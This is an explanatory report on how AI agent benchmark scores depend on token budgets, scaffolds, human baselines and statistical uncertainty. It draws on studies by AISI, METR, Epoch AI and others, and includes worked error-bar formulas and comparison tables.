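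AISI's hacking attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and just under $60 at most. At $10 each, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. AISI found that success rises by about the same amount each time the budget doubles, so each further gain costs twice as much as the last. It is working on ways to predict results at large budgets from cheaper runs.

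Matching budgets also requires choosing a unit. In Kapoor and colleagues' comparisons, Claude Opus 4.1 was among the most efficient models on three of eight benchmarks when they counted tokens, but on only one when they counted dollars, because its tokens cost far more than its rivals'. Tokens are better for tracking ability over time because prices change, while dollars are more useful to someone deciding what to buy.

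A common objection to very large budgets is that few people would pay for them. Most users also lack the feedback that AISI's agents received, except in work such as programming, where they can run the code. Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only after a failed check. With GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench, this solved 88.6% of tasks and cost 17% less than using extra-high effort on every task, which solved 83.0%. Part of that gain comes from the second attempt, and the method needs a reliable check.

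McFadyen and colleagues argue that scores at both small and large token budgets matter, because they show what a person with little money could do and what a well-funded group could do. Falling prices will also make today's large budgets more affordable.

AISI and the security company Irregular look for a sensible budget by comparing the cost per success, including failed attempts, at different budgets. Suppose an attempt costs $1 on average with a small budget and succeeds 5% of the time, while a large budget raises the cost to $10 and the success rate to 30%. Each success costs $20 with the small budget and about $33 with the large one. A customer with many routine jobs would choose the small budget if failures were easy to spot. An attacker with one valuable target might pay the extra $13, so a safety test that used only the small budget would underestimate the risk.

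## Scaffolds and shared evaluation software

Two evaluators can give a model the same tasks and token budget and still publish different scores, because the scaffold affects how well the model uses those tokens.

### Where the scaffold affects the score

At the start of each turn, the scaffold builds the model's input from the instructions, the task, tool descriptions and a record of earlier steps. A single sentence in the instructions can affect the result. For example, Epoch AI tells models on SWE-bench Verified not to modify the tests. Without that sentence, a model might rename a method while tidying the code and then fail the hidden tests, even though its fix was sound.

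The scaffold's instructions can also conflict with the task's. AssistantBench, a web research benchmark, tells agents to return an empty answer if they can't find the information. One scaffold told them to return an answer but set a separate field to "false". Kapoor and colleagues found that some models then put an explanation in the answer field, which lowered their scores.

Next, the model writes a request to use a tool, and the scaffold has to interpret it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, the customer service benchmark. One of them runs only the first request if a model asks for several tools at once. It also ends the attempt if the model formats a request badly, while another tolerates the same mistake.

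The scaffold may shorten the history as it grows. In an experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, the simplest scaffold kept every earlier step, up to about 200,000 tokens. Two others kept 32,000 tokens, summarized older steps and searched them for the five most relevant to the current step. Good summaries keep the agent focused, but a summary can also leave out a file the agent needs.

Finally, a scaffold needs rules for ending an attempt. When an agent exceeds Epoch AI's token limit, it must submit whatever it has, so an unfinished patch can still pass. Some scaffolds also let an agent give up. In a joint test by several governments, described below, one model gave up in about 40% of its failed attempts and another in fewer than 10%.

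A scaffold can handle so much of a task that the score no longer depends on the model. In ComtradeBench, an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable server, removes duplicates and submits the rest. The original scaffold retried failed requests, moved through the pages of results and cleaned the data. A script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, while agents built on Kimi and Claude scored 97.5. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues later ran seven models with this scaffold on one task, and all seven submitted identical files. When the models had to carry out the scaffold's steps themselves, four still got every record right, GPT-4o averaged 0.4 out of 1, and the other two scored zero.

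### How far scores move

Kapoor and colleagues ran the same models with scaffolds built for each benchmark and with a general-purpose scaffold. The specialized scaffold scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard. The general-purpose scaffold cost less in 20 of those 24 comparisons.

Scores could differ greatly between scaffolds. In the leaderboard results that Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% with the general scaffold, and GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. Claude's lead stayed at 22 points because both models lost 34, but o4-mini lost nearly 48, so changing the scaffold can also change the gap between models.

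On a web-browsing benchmark, the best scaffold depended on which company made the model. Claude models did better with BrowserUse, which controls the browser through automation software, while OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Allowing only one scaffold would have favored one company's models. The choice also affected cost. GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 to test and Claude Sonnet 4 with BrowserUse cost $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two points.

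Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested three models with minimal, improved and full scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. The improved scaffold added summaries, simpler tool descriptions and retries to the minimal one. The full scaffold also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier step.

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
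|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Each model ranked first with one of the scaffolds. Switching scaffolds changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models changed the score by 2.5 to 5 points. By the paper's calculation, scaffolds caused 7.8 times as much variance in scores as models did.

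That ratio depends heavily on which models and scaffolds they tested. They picked three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and deliberately left useful features out of the minimal scaffold. Testing three models of very different ability with three good scaffolds could easily give the opposite result. Some of the changes in rank could also be due to chance. For example, Kimi led GPT-5.4 by only half a point with the improved scaffold.

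The scaffold also changed how many tokens the models used. GPT-5.4 used 18.9 million tokens with the minimal scaffold and 9.7 million with the improved one, which solved more tasks. The same token budget may therefore be generous with one scaffold and tight with another.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tested three models with each of τ-bench's four scaffolds on the same 15 shopping tasks. The tool-calling scaffold uses the model's built-in format for requesting tools. "Act" has the model write its action as text, "ReAct" has it write its reasoning first, and "few-shot" adds example conversations to the instructions.

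| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Few-shot | 11 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Act | 10 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| ReAct | 8 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

GPT-4o ties for first with one scaffold and comes last with another, but the experiment included only one attempt per task. When Zhang, Motaali and colleagues reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the tool-calling scaffold without changing anything, it solved 13 tasks instead of 11. The largest scaffold effect was four tasks, which is much less impressive when chance alone can change a score by two. None of the differences they tested was statistically significant. The best evidence of a real effect is that ReAct came last for all three models.

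Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. On February 12, 2026, Epoch AI then upgraded its own scaffold, computer environments and token limits together. It reran key models and found that their scores improved "significantly", but its change log doesn't give the size of the improvement. Because the upgrades were made together, nobody can attribute the improvement to the scaffold alone. Epoch AI's main chart now leaves out the older results. A score copied from its page in January 2026 isn't comparable with one from March.

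### Standard and developer scores on SWE-bench Pro

The clearest comparison on SWE-bench Pro is for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 9.5 points higher with Claude Code than with Scale AI's standard scaffold. That difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between first and sixth place on Scale's leaderboard at the time.

In June 2026, the top developer-reported score that Morph listed was 21 points above the top score on Scale's leaderboard. That gap isn't an estimate of the scaffold effect, because the scores belong to different models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4. Even the standard results on Scale's leaderboard don't all use the same scaffold, since some entries use mini-SWE-agent.

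Standard results also take longer to appear. Morph reported in October that Scale's leaderboards hadn't changed since July 9, while Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, already had an 89.9% score in a collection of developers' results. For the newest models, the developer's score may be the only one available.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, runs every model on SWE-bench Pro with a scaffold that offers only a command line. It also ran GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's Codex and reproduced OpenAI's published results. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 models scored higher with Codex. When scores disagree, rerunning the model with the developer's scaffold helps investigate why. If an outsider can match the developer's score this way, the lower score with the standard scaffold probably reflects the scaffold and not a mistake in the test.

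### What shared software fixes

Evaluators can share an evaluation harness, a scaffold or both. These solve different problems.

Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation harness, gives evaluators a common way to define tasks, start computer environments, handle messages and tool calls, and record what happened. Each evaluator still chooses the scaffold, prompts and limits. Epoch AI, for example, uses Inspect to run its own simple scaffold as well as Claude Code and Codex. Two reports that mention Inspect may therefore describe evaluations with very different scaffolds, prompts and limits.

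Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard has its own harness. It accepts any scaffold that can take a task and return an answer through a small piece of Python code, and it records tokens and costs the same way for every scaffold. The leaderboard's first results covered nine models and nine benchmarks, with 21,730 attempts that cost about $40,000 in total.

Keeping full logs helped the project catch an error that the scores alone would not have shown. The few-shot scaffold for τ-bench's airline tasks included examples from the test itself, so Kapoor and colleagues discarded the scaffold's results. The harness can't control what happens on the companies' servers, though. Some providers replaced a model without changing its name, and resellers can serve the same model compressed to different degrees.

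SWE-bench's bash-only leaderboard also fixes the scaffold. Every model uses mini-SWE-agent with the same settings and a command line as its only tool, and the SWE-bench team doesn't tune the setup to raise scores. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) welcomed a new round of results because they didn't come from the AI companies.

The SWE-bench team warns that even results on this leaderboard may not be comparable if they come from different versions of mini-SWE-agent. Version 1 extracts commands from the model's text, while version 2 uses the model's built-in format for tool calls. The team also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero in version 1 where possible, but leaves it at the default in version 2.

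### METR's move to Inspect

METR switched from Vivaria, the harness it had built in 2023, to Inspect. It compared time horizons for five models on the original task suite to isolate the effect of the switch.

| Model | Horizon with Vivaria | Horizon with Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
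| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria when METR compared their scores task by task. METR thinks these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and prompts that came with Vivaria. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon increased a lot, but its scores did not change significantly, which shows how much a horizon can move by chance.

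The effect also depended on the tasks. On the new suite, all three models that METR ran with both harnesses had nearly the same horizon with each. Readers therefore can't use a fixed percentage to convert a Vivaria result into an Inspect one.

### What national institutes learned from running the same tests

Government institutes from several countries have jointly tested models with common software. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two unnamed open models on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench (40 tasks) and InterCode (79 tasks). AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia's institute started with the same setup in Inspect: ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens, a temperature of 0.7, and tools for running shell commands and Python. Each institute then changed different settings.

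Most of the changes made little difference. Removing a tool or rewriting the prompt had no significant effect on the success rate in the main statistical analysis. When a tool was missing, the agents ran Python from the command line or shell commands from Python. These workarounds used far more tokens. On InterCode, removing the Python tool multiplied token use by 13 for Model E and by 120 for Model F. With a much smaller token budget, removing the tool could have caused many failures.

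Higher temperatures did lower Model E's success rate, but they barely changed Model F's. Model F had additional settings that limited it to more probable words, which may have protected it, so giving both models the same temperature didn't put them under the same conditions. The exercise's closing list of lessons mistakenly swaps the two models.

Shared software can also spread the same mistake to every institute that uses it. A keyword search found signs of problems with the computer environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts on InterCode and 13% of Model E's. One task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and this error directly caused four failures in ten attempts. If three institutes use that task, their scores can be close to each other and all too low.

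A separate part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of private information, had a similar problem. Agents used GitHub's normal search syntax, but the imitation of GitHub's search tool didn't support it.

Seah and colleagues recommend checking that every task can be completed, setting the token limit high enough that more tokens wouldn't help, and trying different settings on a few tasks before the full test. They also suggest choosing the best settings for each model, which makes the setup less uniform across models.

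### The case against a common scaffold

A shared scaffold can favor models that were trained with similar tools. A developer may train a model on thousands of tasks with one editing tool, and the model may then do worse with another. An evaluator who gives every model the same unfamiliar tool therefore underestimates some models more than others.

The results for browsing agents and for GPT-5.4 with Codex support this objection. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also cite a result from the software company LangChain, in which a scaffold tuned for one model scored lower with a different model. Epoch AI tries to reduce the problem by offering two editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. This helps those two companies most, although other developers often adopt the same tools.

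The opposite approach is to let each developer use its best scaffold, but then the score also depends on how much work the developer put into the scaffold. An outside evaluator is unlikely to spend months tuning one for every competitor. The developer's scaffold may also make extra attempts at a task and select which one to submit.

Evaluators can answer both objections by reporting two scores, one with a common scaffold and one with the best available. Epoch AI comes close to this by reporting results for Claude Code and Codex alongside its own scaffold. If Model A beats Model B in both setups, the scaffold probably doesn't explain the lead. If the order changes, which model is better depends on how people will use them.

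The two scores also suit different purposes. Scores from a common scaffold are better for tracking how models improve over time, as long as the scaffold stays the same. Scores from the best available scaffold matter more for a safety threshold, because a company automating its research would have strong reason to use that scaffold. For someone choosing a product, comparing complete agents is more useful, because they will use the scaffold as well as the model.

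Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept either a common scaffold or a test that deliberately varies the scaffold. The smallest such test runs two models on each of two scaffolds. They think a common scaffold still needs to be described, because its design affects which models do well.

### What a report should disclose for a rerun

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a "harness card" that lists a scaffold's settings under seven headings, including tools and permissions. The table combines the card's main items with details that caused problems in the studies above.

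| What to disclose | Example from a published setup |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, provider, date and sampling settings | SWE-bench's bash-only runs: temperature of zero in version 1, default in version 2 |
| Full text of the prompts, including reminders during the attempt | Epoch AI: tells the model its remaining token budget after every turn |
| Tools, their descriptions and their error messages | Epoch AI: a command line and two kinds of editing tool |
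| How much history the model sees, and how the scaffold shortens it | Zhang, Xu and colleagues: 32,000 tokens, with summaries of older steps |
| Which errors lead to a retry and which end the attempt | Zhang, Xu and colleagues: up to three tries after a timeout or network error |
| Limits, and what happens to unfinished work | Epoch AI: 2 million new tokens and 20 million reread from storage, then the agent must submit |
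| Task list, software versions, hardware and internet access | Epoch AI: 484 tasks, software from SWE-bench version 2.1.0, no internet access |
| Version number and a log of changes | Epoch AI: version 2.0.0 marks the overhaul of February 2026 |
| Transcripts of the attempts | Kapoor and colleagues: all logs published |

A report needs to include a commercial scaffold's version number as well as its name, because companies update products such as Claude Code, and a later version may have different prompts and tools.

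An exact rerun may become impossible if the provider changes or retires the model. Readers can still use saved transcripts to check whether the agent lacked a tool, ran into a broken environment or stopped early, and they can regrade the original attempts if someone finds a scoring error.

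## The humans behind expert-level claims

A claim that an agent performs at expert level compares the agent's score with a score from people. People's scores depend on their tools, time limits and instructions, just as an agent's do. The paper that introduced the benchmark is usually the best source for these conditions, which are often in an appendix.

### Who took part

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 machine learning experts, who worked under the same conditions as the agents. The experts scored above zero in 82% of the attempts, but matched or beat the reference solution, which defines a score of 1, in only 24%. An agent can therefore score below 1 and still do better than most of the expert attempts.

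The table adds the baselines from Kwa et al., Chan et al. and Starace et al. In the last two rows, people only estimated how long the work would take.

| Baseline | People | Familiarity with the code | Time | Goal or incentive | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 61 experts from METR's pool of contractors | New to it | 8 hours | Highest possible score, with bonuses | AI tools allowed; 1 to 6 H100 GPUs |
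| HCAST, the source of most of METR's task times | Contractors with about five years' experience | New to it | Paid for up to 8 hours per task | Bonuses for succeeding and for beating other contractors' times | AI tools banned |
| MLE-bench | Everyone who entered 75 past Kaggle competitions | Learned the problem as they competed | Often weeks or months | Medals, and prizes averaging about $26,000 per competition | Whatever existed at the time |
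| PaperBench | 8 current or former machine learning PhD students, chosen by résumé and a technical test | Worked on papers they felt confident about, without the original code | Part-time over four weeks | As much progress as possible | AI assistants allowed; usually one A10 GPU |
| SWE-bench Verified time estimates | 93 developers working with OpenAI | Left out the time needed to learn the code | No timed attempt | Judge how long a fix would take | None |
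| MLE-bench difficulty levels | OpenAI's benchmark team | Imagined an experienced engineer | No timed attempt | Sort tasks into under 2 hours, 2 to 10 hours, and over 10 | Left out the time spent training models |

Anyone can enter most Kaggle competitions, so beating the median entrant is a much weaker result than winning a medal. OpenAI's o1-preview beat the median in 29.4% of competitions and won a medal in 16.9%.

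PaperBench's "expert" score comes from three papers. Three people attempted each paper, and only the person with the best result after a week kept going. The human score was 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. But o1's score is an average over three runs, so part of the gap comes from comparing the best of three with an average. Comparing the 41.4% with a model's score on all 20 papers would be even less fair.

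Human baselines can also become outdated as the AI tools people use improve. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight. The trial was small and covered one task, but it suggests that RE-Bench's experts would do better today than they did with the AI tools of 2024.

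The same method can replace developers' estimates of the hours that AI saves, because random assignment measures the difference directly.

### Why the winner can change with time

In 2024, the answer to whether agents or experts were better at RE-Bench depended on how long they had.

| Total time per environment | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
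| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

Wijk and colleagues found that agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as people did. Most scored close to zero, but a few were very good. On the GPU program, agents built on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each beat all nine experts. People started more slowly but gained more from extra time.

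The human result at 32 hours is the best of several shorter attempts by different experts, such as four attempts of eight hours each. It shows what a small team could achieve by working separately and keeping the best solution, which may differ from what one person could achieve in four eight-hour days.

PaperBench had a similar pattern. o1 wrote a lot of code quickly and led at first, but its score mostly leveled off after an hour, and people overtook it after 24 hours. Starace and colleagues suggest that the people spent the early hours understanding the paper they were replicating.

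The experts' narrow lead at eight hours is now gone. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached METR's pass mark, an average expert's score, in 97% of its RE-Bench runs. The pass rate doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 would beat the best of four experts, a higher standard than the average.

Faisal reports a work-week horizon for GPT-6 Astra. METR only estimated the human times for its new long tasks, so this horizon is not the same kind of evidence as a contest in which experts and agents both worked for a week.

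A reader should also check whether people and agents had equal time. On MLE-bench, an agent had 24 hours to compete with people who may have had months. That favored the people, but the agent could use methods invented after the competition closed, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge as an advantage. The two effects don't necessarily cancel out.

### What happens to failed attempts

METR calculates human completion times from successful attempts only. It uses the geometric mean of those times, which for four attempts means multiplying the four times together and taking the fourth root. One very slow attempt raises this mean less than it would raise an ordinary average.

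Suppose ten people attempt a task. Four succeed, in 2, 3, 3 and 4 hours, and the other six give up after 7 hours each. METR's method gives a time of 2.9 hours. But the group worked for 54 hours, or 13.5 hours per success, so an employer who paid for all the work would consider it a much longer task.

METR leaves out the failures because some of them are weak evidence of how hard a task is for an AI. Some contractors lacked the right expertise or gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. The bonuses also gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or to abandon a hard task for one likely to pay better.

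Estimating task times from only successful human attempts makes them too short, which makes models' time horizons too short as well. Kwa and colleagues report 286 successes on HCAST and RE-Bench, but give the total number of attempts as 558 in one place and 454 in another, so the success rate was either 51% or 63%. It was often below 50% on longer tasks, so the bias is probably largest there.

METR's method for calculating a model's time horizon gives its own contractors a horizon of only about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them for up to eight. Kwa and colleagues think the pay scheme made this figure artificially low. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore has not necessarily overtaken skilled professionals.

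The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how much a horizon estimate can depend on the contractors' motivation. It defines a model's horizon as the task length at which the model and people succeed equally often. By this method, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, but it would be 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people did about twice as well as METR's contractors on the longest tasks. The estimated date at which models reach human level would move much less, from early to late 2026.

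### Estimated times and newcomers

In METR's first suite, 21 of 169 task times were researchers' estimates, based on similar tasks and informal test runs. Estimates were much more common among the long tasks, which most affect the strongest models' horizons.

Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may help explain why Fithian found that difficulty stays roughly flat for tasks shorter than 30 minutes. Because of this flat stretch, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

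METR's contractors are also new to the code they work on. To test how much this matters, METR gave contractors several real issues from one of its own software projects and compared their work with that of the staff who maintain the project.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes, and the fix still needed changes | About 5.5 |
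| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes, on a slightly different version | 14 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 |

The three models METR tested succeeded at rates consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. An agent that can handle a "90-minute" issue on this project may therefore be doing work that takes an employee five minutes. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only four comparisons.

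Dividing every METR horizon by 5 or 18 would be a mistake, because METR designs most of its tasks to need little background knowledge. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer. The contractors are probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens task times, but their lack of familiarity lengthens them. Nobody knows the net effect for a typical workplace.

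### The November 2026 reanalysis

ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's horizons without treating the human times as exact, and tested the effects of failed attempts, having only a few attempts per task, and relying on estimates.

Taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%, which would turn a two-hour horizon into one of about 2 hours 34 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Including the uncertainty in the human times also widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%.

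A systematic error could matter more, because METR's contractors as a group might be faster or slower than the experts a reader has in mind. ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the typical difference between people's times on the same task would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A two-hour horizon could then be as short as 52 minutes or as long as 4 hours 36 minutes.

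The doubling time changed by less than 10%, because an error that affects all tasks equally multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor. Suppose one model has a horizon of 15 minutes and another, released a year later, has a horizon of 120 minutes, which is three doublings in a year. If every human time should be 2.3 times as long, the horizons become 34.5 and 276 minutes, which are still three doublings apart.

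The correction for failed attempts may vary between models, but not by enough to change the trend much. Even if it were 28% for the oldest model and 47% for the newest, it would add only a fifth of a doubling to the gap between them. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is more than seven doublings above the original GPT-4's.

An error that affects long and short tasks differently can change the doubling time. If the times for the long tasks alone were half what they should be, the horizons in the example would be 15 and 240 minutes, which is four doublings in a year. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest contractors. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and asked METR for the data.

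An error of this kind may explain why METR found a shorter doubling time on SWE-bench Verified than on its own tasks (about 70 days compared with 104, for models from 2024). Kwa and colleagues suspect the developers' time estimates are partly responsible. Leaving out the time needed to learn the code makes a short task look much shorter but has little effect on a long one. This makes weaker models' horizons too low, so progress looks faster than it is.

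### How to test an expert-level claim

A reader can ask which experts took part, how many, under what conditions and on which tasks. The table applies these questions to two claims someone might make from published results. Kaggle requires five gold medals for its Grandmaster title, and o1-preview averaged seven on MLE-bench.

| Question | "o1-preview is as good as a Kaggle Grandmaster" | "Claude Opus 4.6 does expert-level AI research" |
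|---|---|---|
| Which experts? | The top teams among everyone who entered | Machine learning experts hired by METR |
| How many? | From under 100 to over 1,000 teams per competition | 61, with about ten attempts per RE-Bench environment |
| Under what conditions? | People had older tools and often much more time; OpenAI also remade many of the test sets | About eight hours, with the AI tools of 2024 |
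| On which tasks? | 75 competitions with clear goals and clean data, some of which never awarded medals | Seven self-contained engineering problems |

A defensible version of the second claim is that Opus 4.6 nearly always matches what an average expert from METR's pool achieved in a day on the RE-Bench problems. This version doesn't cover choosing a research question or working on a large, unfamiliar codebase.

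The answer can change when models are compared with an organization's own staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard it expects of an employee. This doesn't contradict the RE-Bench results, because Epoch AI used different tasks and a different standard. The staff standard is more relevant to an employer deciding whether to hand over a job to a model.

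## Statistical uncertainty with few tasks

Two reports can match on every point covered so far, from the tasks to the human baseline, and still publish different scores for their agents by chance. An error bar shows how large a difference chance could produce. If a report doesn't give one, a reader can roughly estimate it from the score and the number of tasks.

### An error bar from two numbers

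Suppose an agent makes one attempt at each of n unrelated tasks and solves a share p of them. The standard error of its score is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the agent's true success rate, which is the share of tasks it would solve given an unlimited supply of similar ones.

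Epoch AI runs 484 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A score of 75% on these tasks has a standard error of about 2 points, so its 95% confidence interval is about 71% to 79%. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many tasks, or 1,936.

The shortcut breaks down when there are few tasks or the score is close to 0% or 100%. An agent that solved ten tasks out of ten would have a standard error of zero, as if nobody could doubt that it would solve the eleventh. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With z = 1.96, it runs between the two values of:

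(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For an agent that completes six tasks out of ten, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is (0.792 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or 31% to 83%. That range includes agents that fail two-thirds of the time and agents that fail about one time in six. For ten tasks out of ten, the interval is 72% to 100%.

Some scores in safety reports come from suites not much larger than this. GPT-6 Astra's score of 32 out of 41 bugs on OpenAI's debugging test gives an interval of 63% to 88%.

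### Why more attempts don't replace more tasks

A score can be off because the agent had a lucky run or because the evaluator happened to pick tasks that suit it. Repeating the runs reduces only the first kind of error.

As an example based on METR's description of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, suppose an agent always solves a third of 100 tasks, never solves another third, and has even odds on the rest. Its average score is 50%.

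| Design | Standard error if someone reruns the same tasks | Standard error if someone uses new, similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 attempt each | 2.9 points | 5.0 points |
| 100 tasks, 6 attempts each | 1.2 points | 4.2 points |
| 100 tasks, 100 attempts each | 0.3 points | 4.1 points |
| 400 tasks, 1 attempt each | 1.4 points | 2.5 points |

Increasing the number of attempts per task from one to 100 nearly eliminates run-to-run noise but barely changes the last column. Testing 400 tasks once each takes fewer runs than testing 100 tasks six times each (400 rather than 600), and it gives a much better estimate of how the agent would do on new tasks.

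Fithian found the same pattern in METR's data. If attempts at a task had been independent given its human completion time, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Most extra attempts therefore gave the same result as the first.

The two columns also show why error bars from different reports can mean different things. Anthropic gives a standard error of about two points for Claude Opus 5 on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. If Opus 5's results were spread like those in the example, the choice of 66 tasks alone would contribute a standard error of about five points, so Anthropic's figure probably covers only run-to-run noise. That suits comparing the score with a leaderboard that uses the same tasks, but is too small for a claim about command-line work in general.

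### Related tasks

The formula for the standard error assumes that, for an agent of a given general ability, success on one task doesn't change the chance of success on another. In practice, an agent that can make a small crossword can probably make a large one. Statisticians call groups of related tasks like these clusters.

If each cluster has m tasks and the correlation between results within a cluster is r, the suite is worth about as much as this many unrelated tasks:

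effective number of tasks = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If 100 tasks fall into 20 groups of five, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent tasks is about 33. The standard error for a score of 50% is then 8.7 percentage points, compared with 5 if all 100 tasks were independent.

METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families of up to 20 tasks each, and Fithian treats the family as the unit when calculating confidence intervals. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are also clustered, since nearly half come from Django. The margin of 4 points for a score of 75% is therefore too narrow for estimating how the agent would do on Python projects in general.

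### Comparing two models task by task

Suppose Model A solves 60 of 100 tasks and Model B solves 50 of the same 100. If a report gives only these totals, the 95% interval for A's lead is 10 points plus or minus 14, so B could be ahead. With the results for each task, the answer may be clearer. Two invented sets of results have the same totals:

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Both models solve the task | 48 | 30 |
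| Only A solves it | 12 | 30 |
| Only B solves it | 2 | 20 |
| Neither solves it | 38 | 20 |
| A's lead | 10 points | 10 points |
| 95% interval for the lead | 3 to 17 points | −4 to 24 points |

Only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails help to separate the two models. If a is the number that only A solves, b the number that only B solves, and n the total number of tasks, the standard error of the lead is √(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n. In the first case, A wins 12 of the 14 tasks on which the models differ. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time. In the second case, A wins 30 of 50, and equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time.

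The first case is more typical, because models tend to fail the same tasks. Comparing task by task removes the luck that affects both models, such as a suite with unusually many easy tasks. It doesn't remove run-to-run luck, which moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 11 to 13 of 15 tasks when researchers reran τ-bench unchanged.

### What more tasks can't fix

An error bar calculated from the number of tasks doesn't account for the choice of scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured how much that omission matters in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. Most of their data come from Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 29,923 attempts on nine benchmarks by 54 models (counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model) and 13 scaffolds. They checked their results on a smaller collection, the Harbor Index.

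The variation in each benchmark's results was divided by source. Some of it comes from differences in task difficulty, and some from differences in how well models and scaffolds perform overall. Some comes from particular combinations, such as a model that does unusually well with one scaffold or on one task, and the rest is chance.

They then calculated reliability, a number from 0 to 1 that shows how much of the variation in a ranking comes from the thing a reader wants to measure. For ranking models on one benchmark, it is:

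reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s))

M is the variance of the lasting differences between models. T is how much the models' relative strengths vary between tasks, S is how much they vary between scaffolds, and R is the remaining chance variation. The evaluator uses t tasks and s scaffolds. Adding tasks reduces the error from T and R, but the error from S falls only with more scaffolds.

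This example uses invented values of 1 for M, T and S, and the value of 3.29 that Hardy and colleagues' method fixes for R. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, reliability is 0.64. Raising the number of tasks to 5,000 increases it only to 0.67, while using four scaffolds with 50 tasks increases it to 0.78.

Results on the real benchmarks were similar. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. CORE-Bench Hard has only 45 tasks, but model rankings were more consistent across its scaffolds than across those of any other benchmark.

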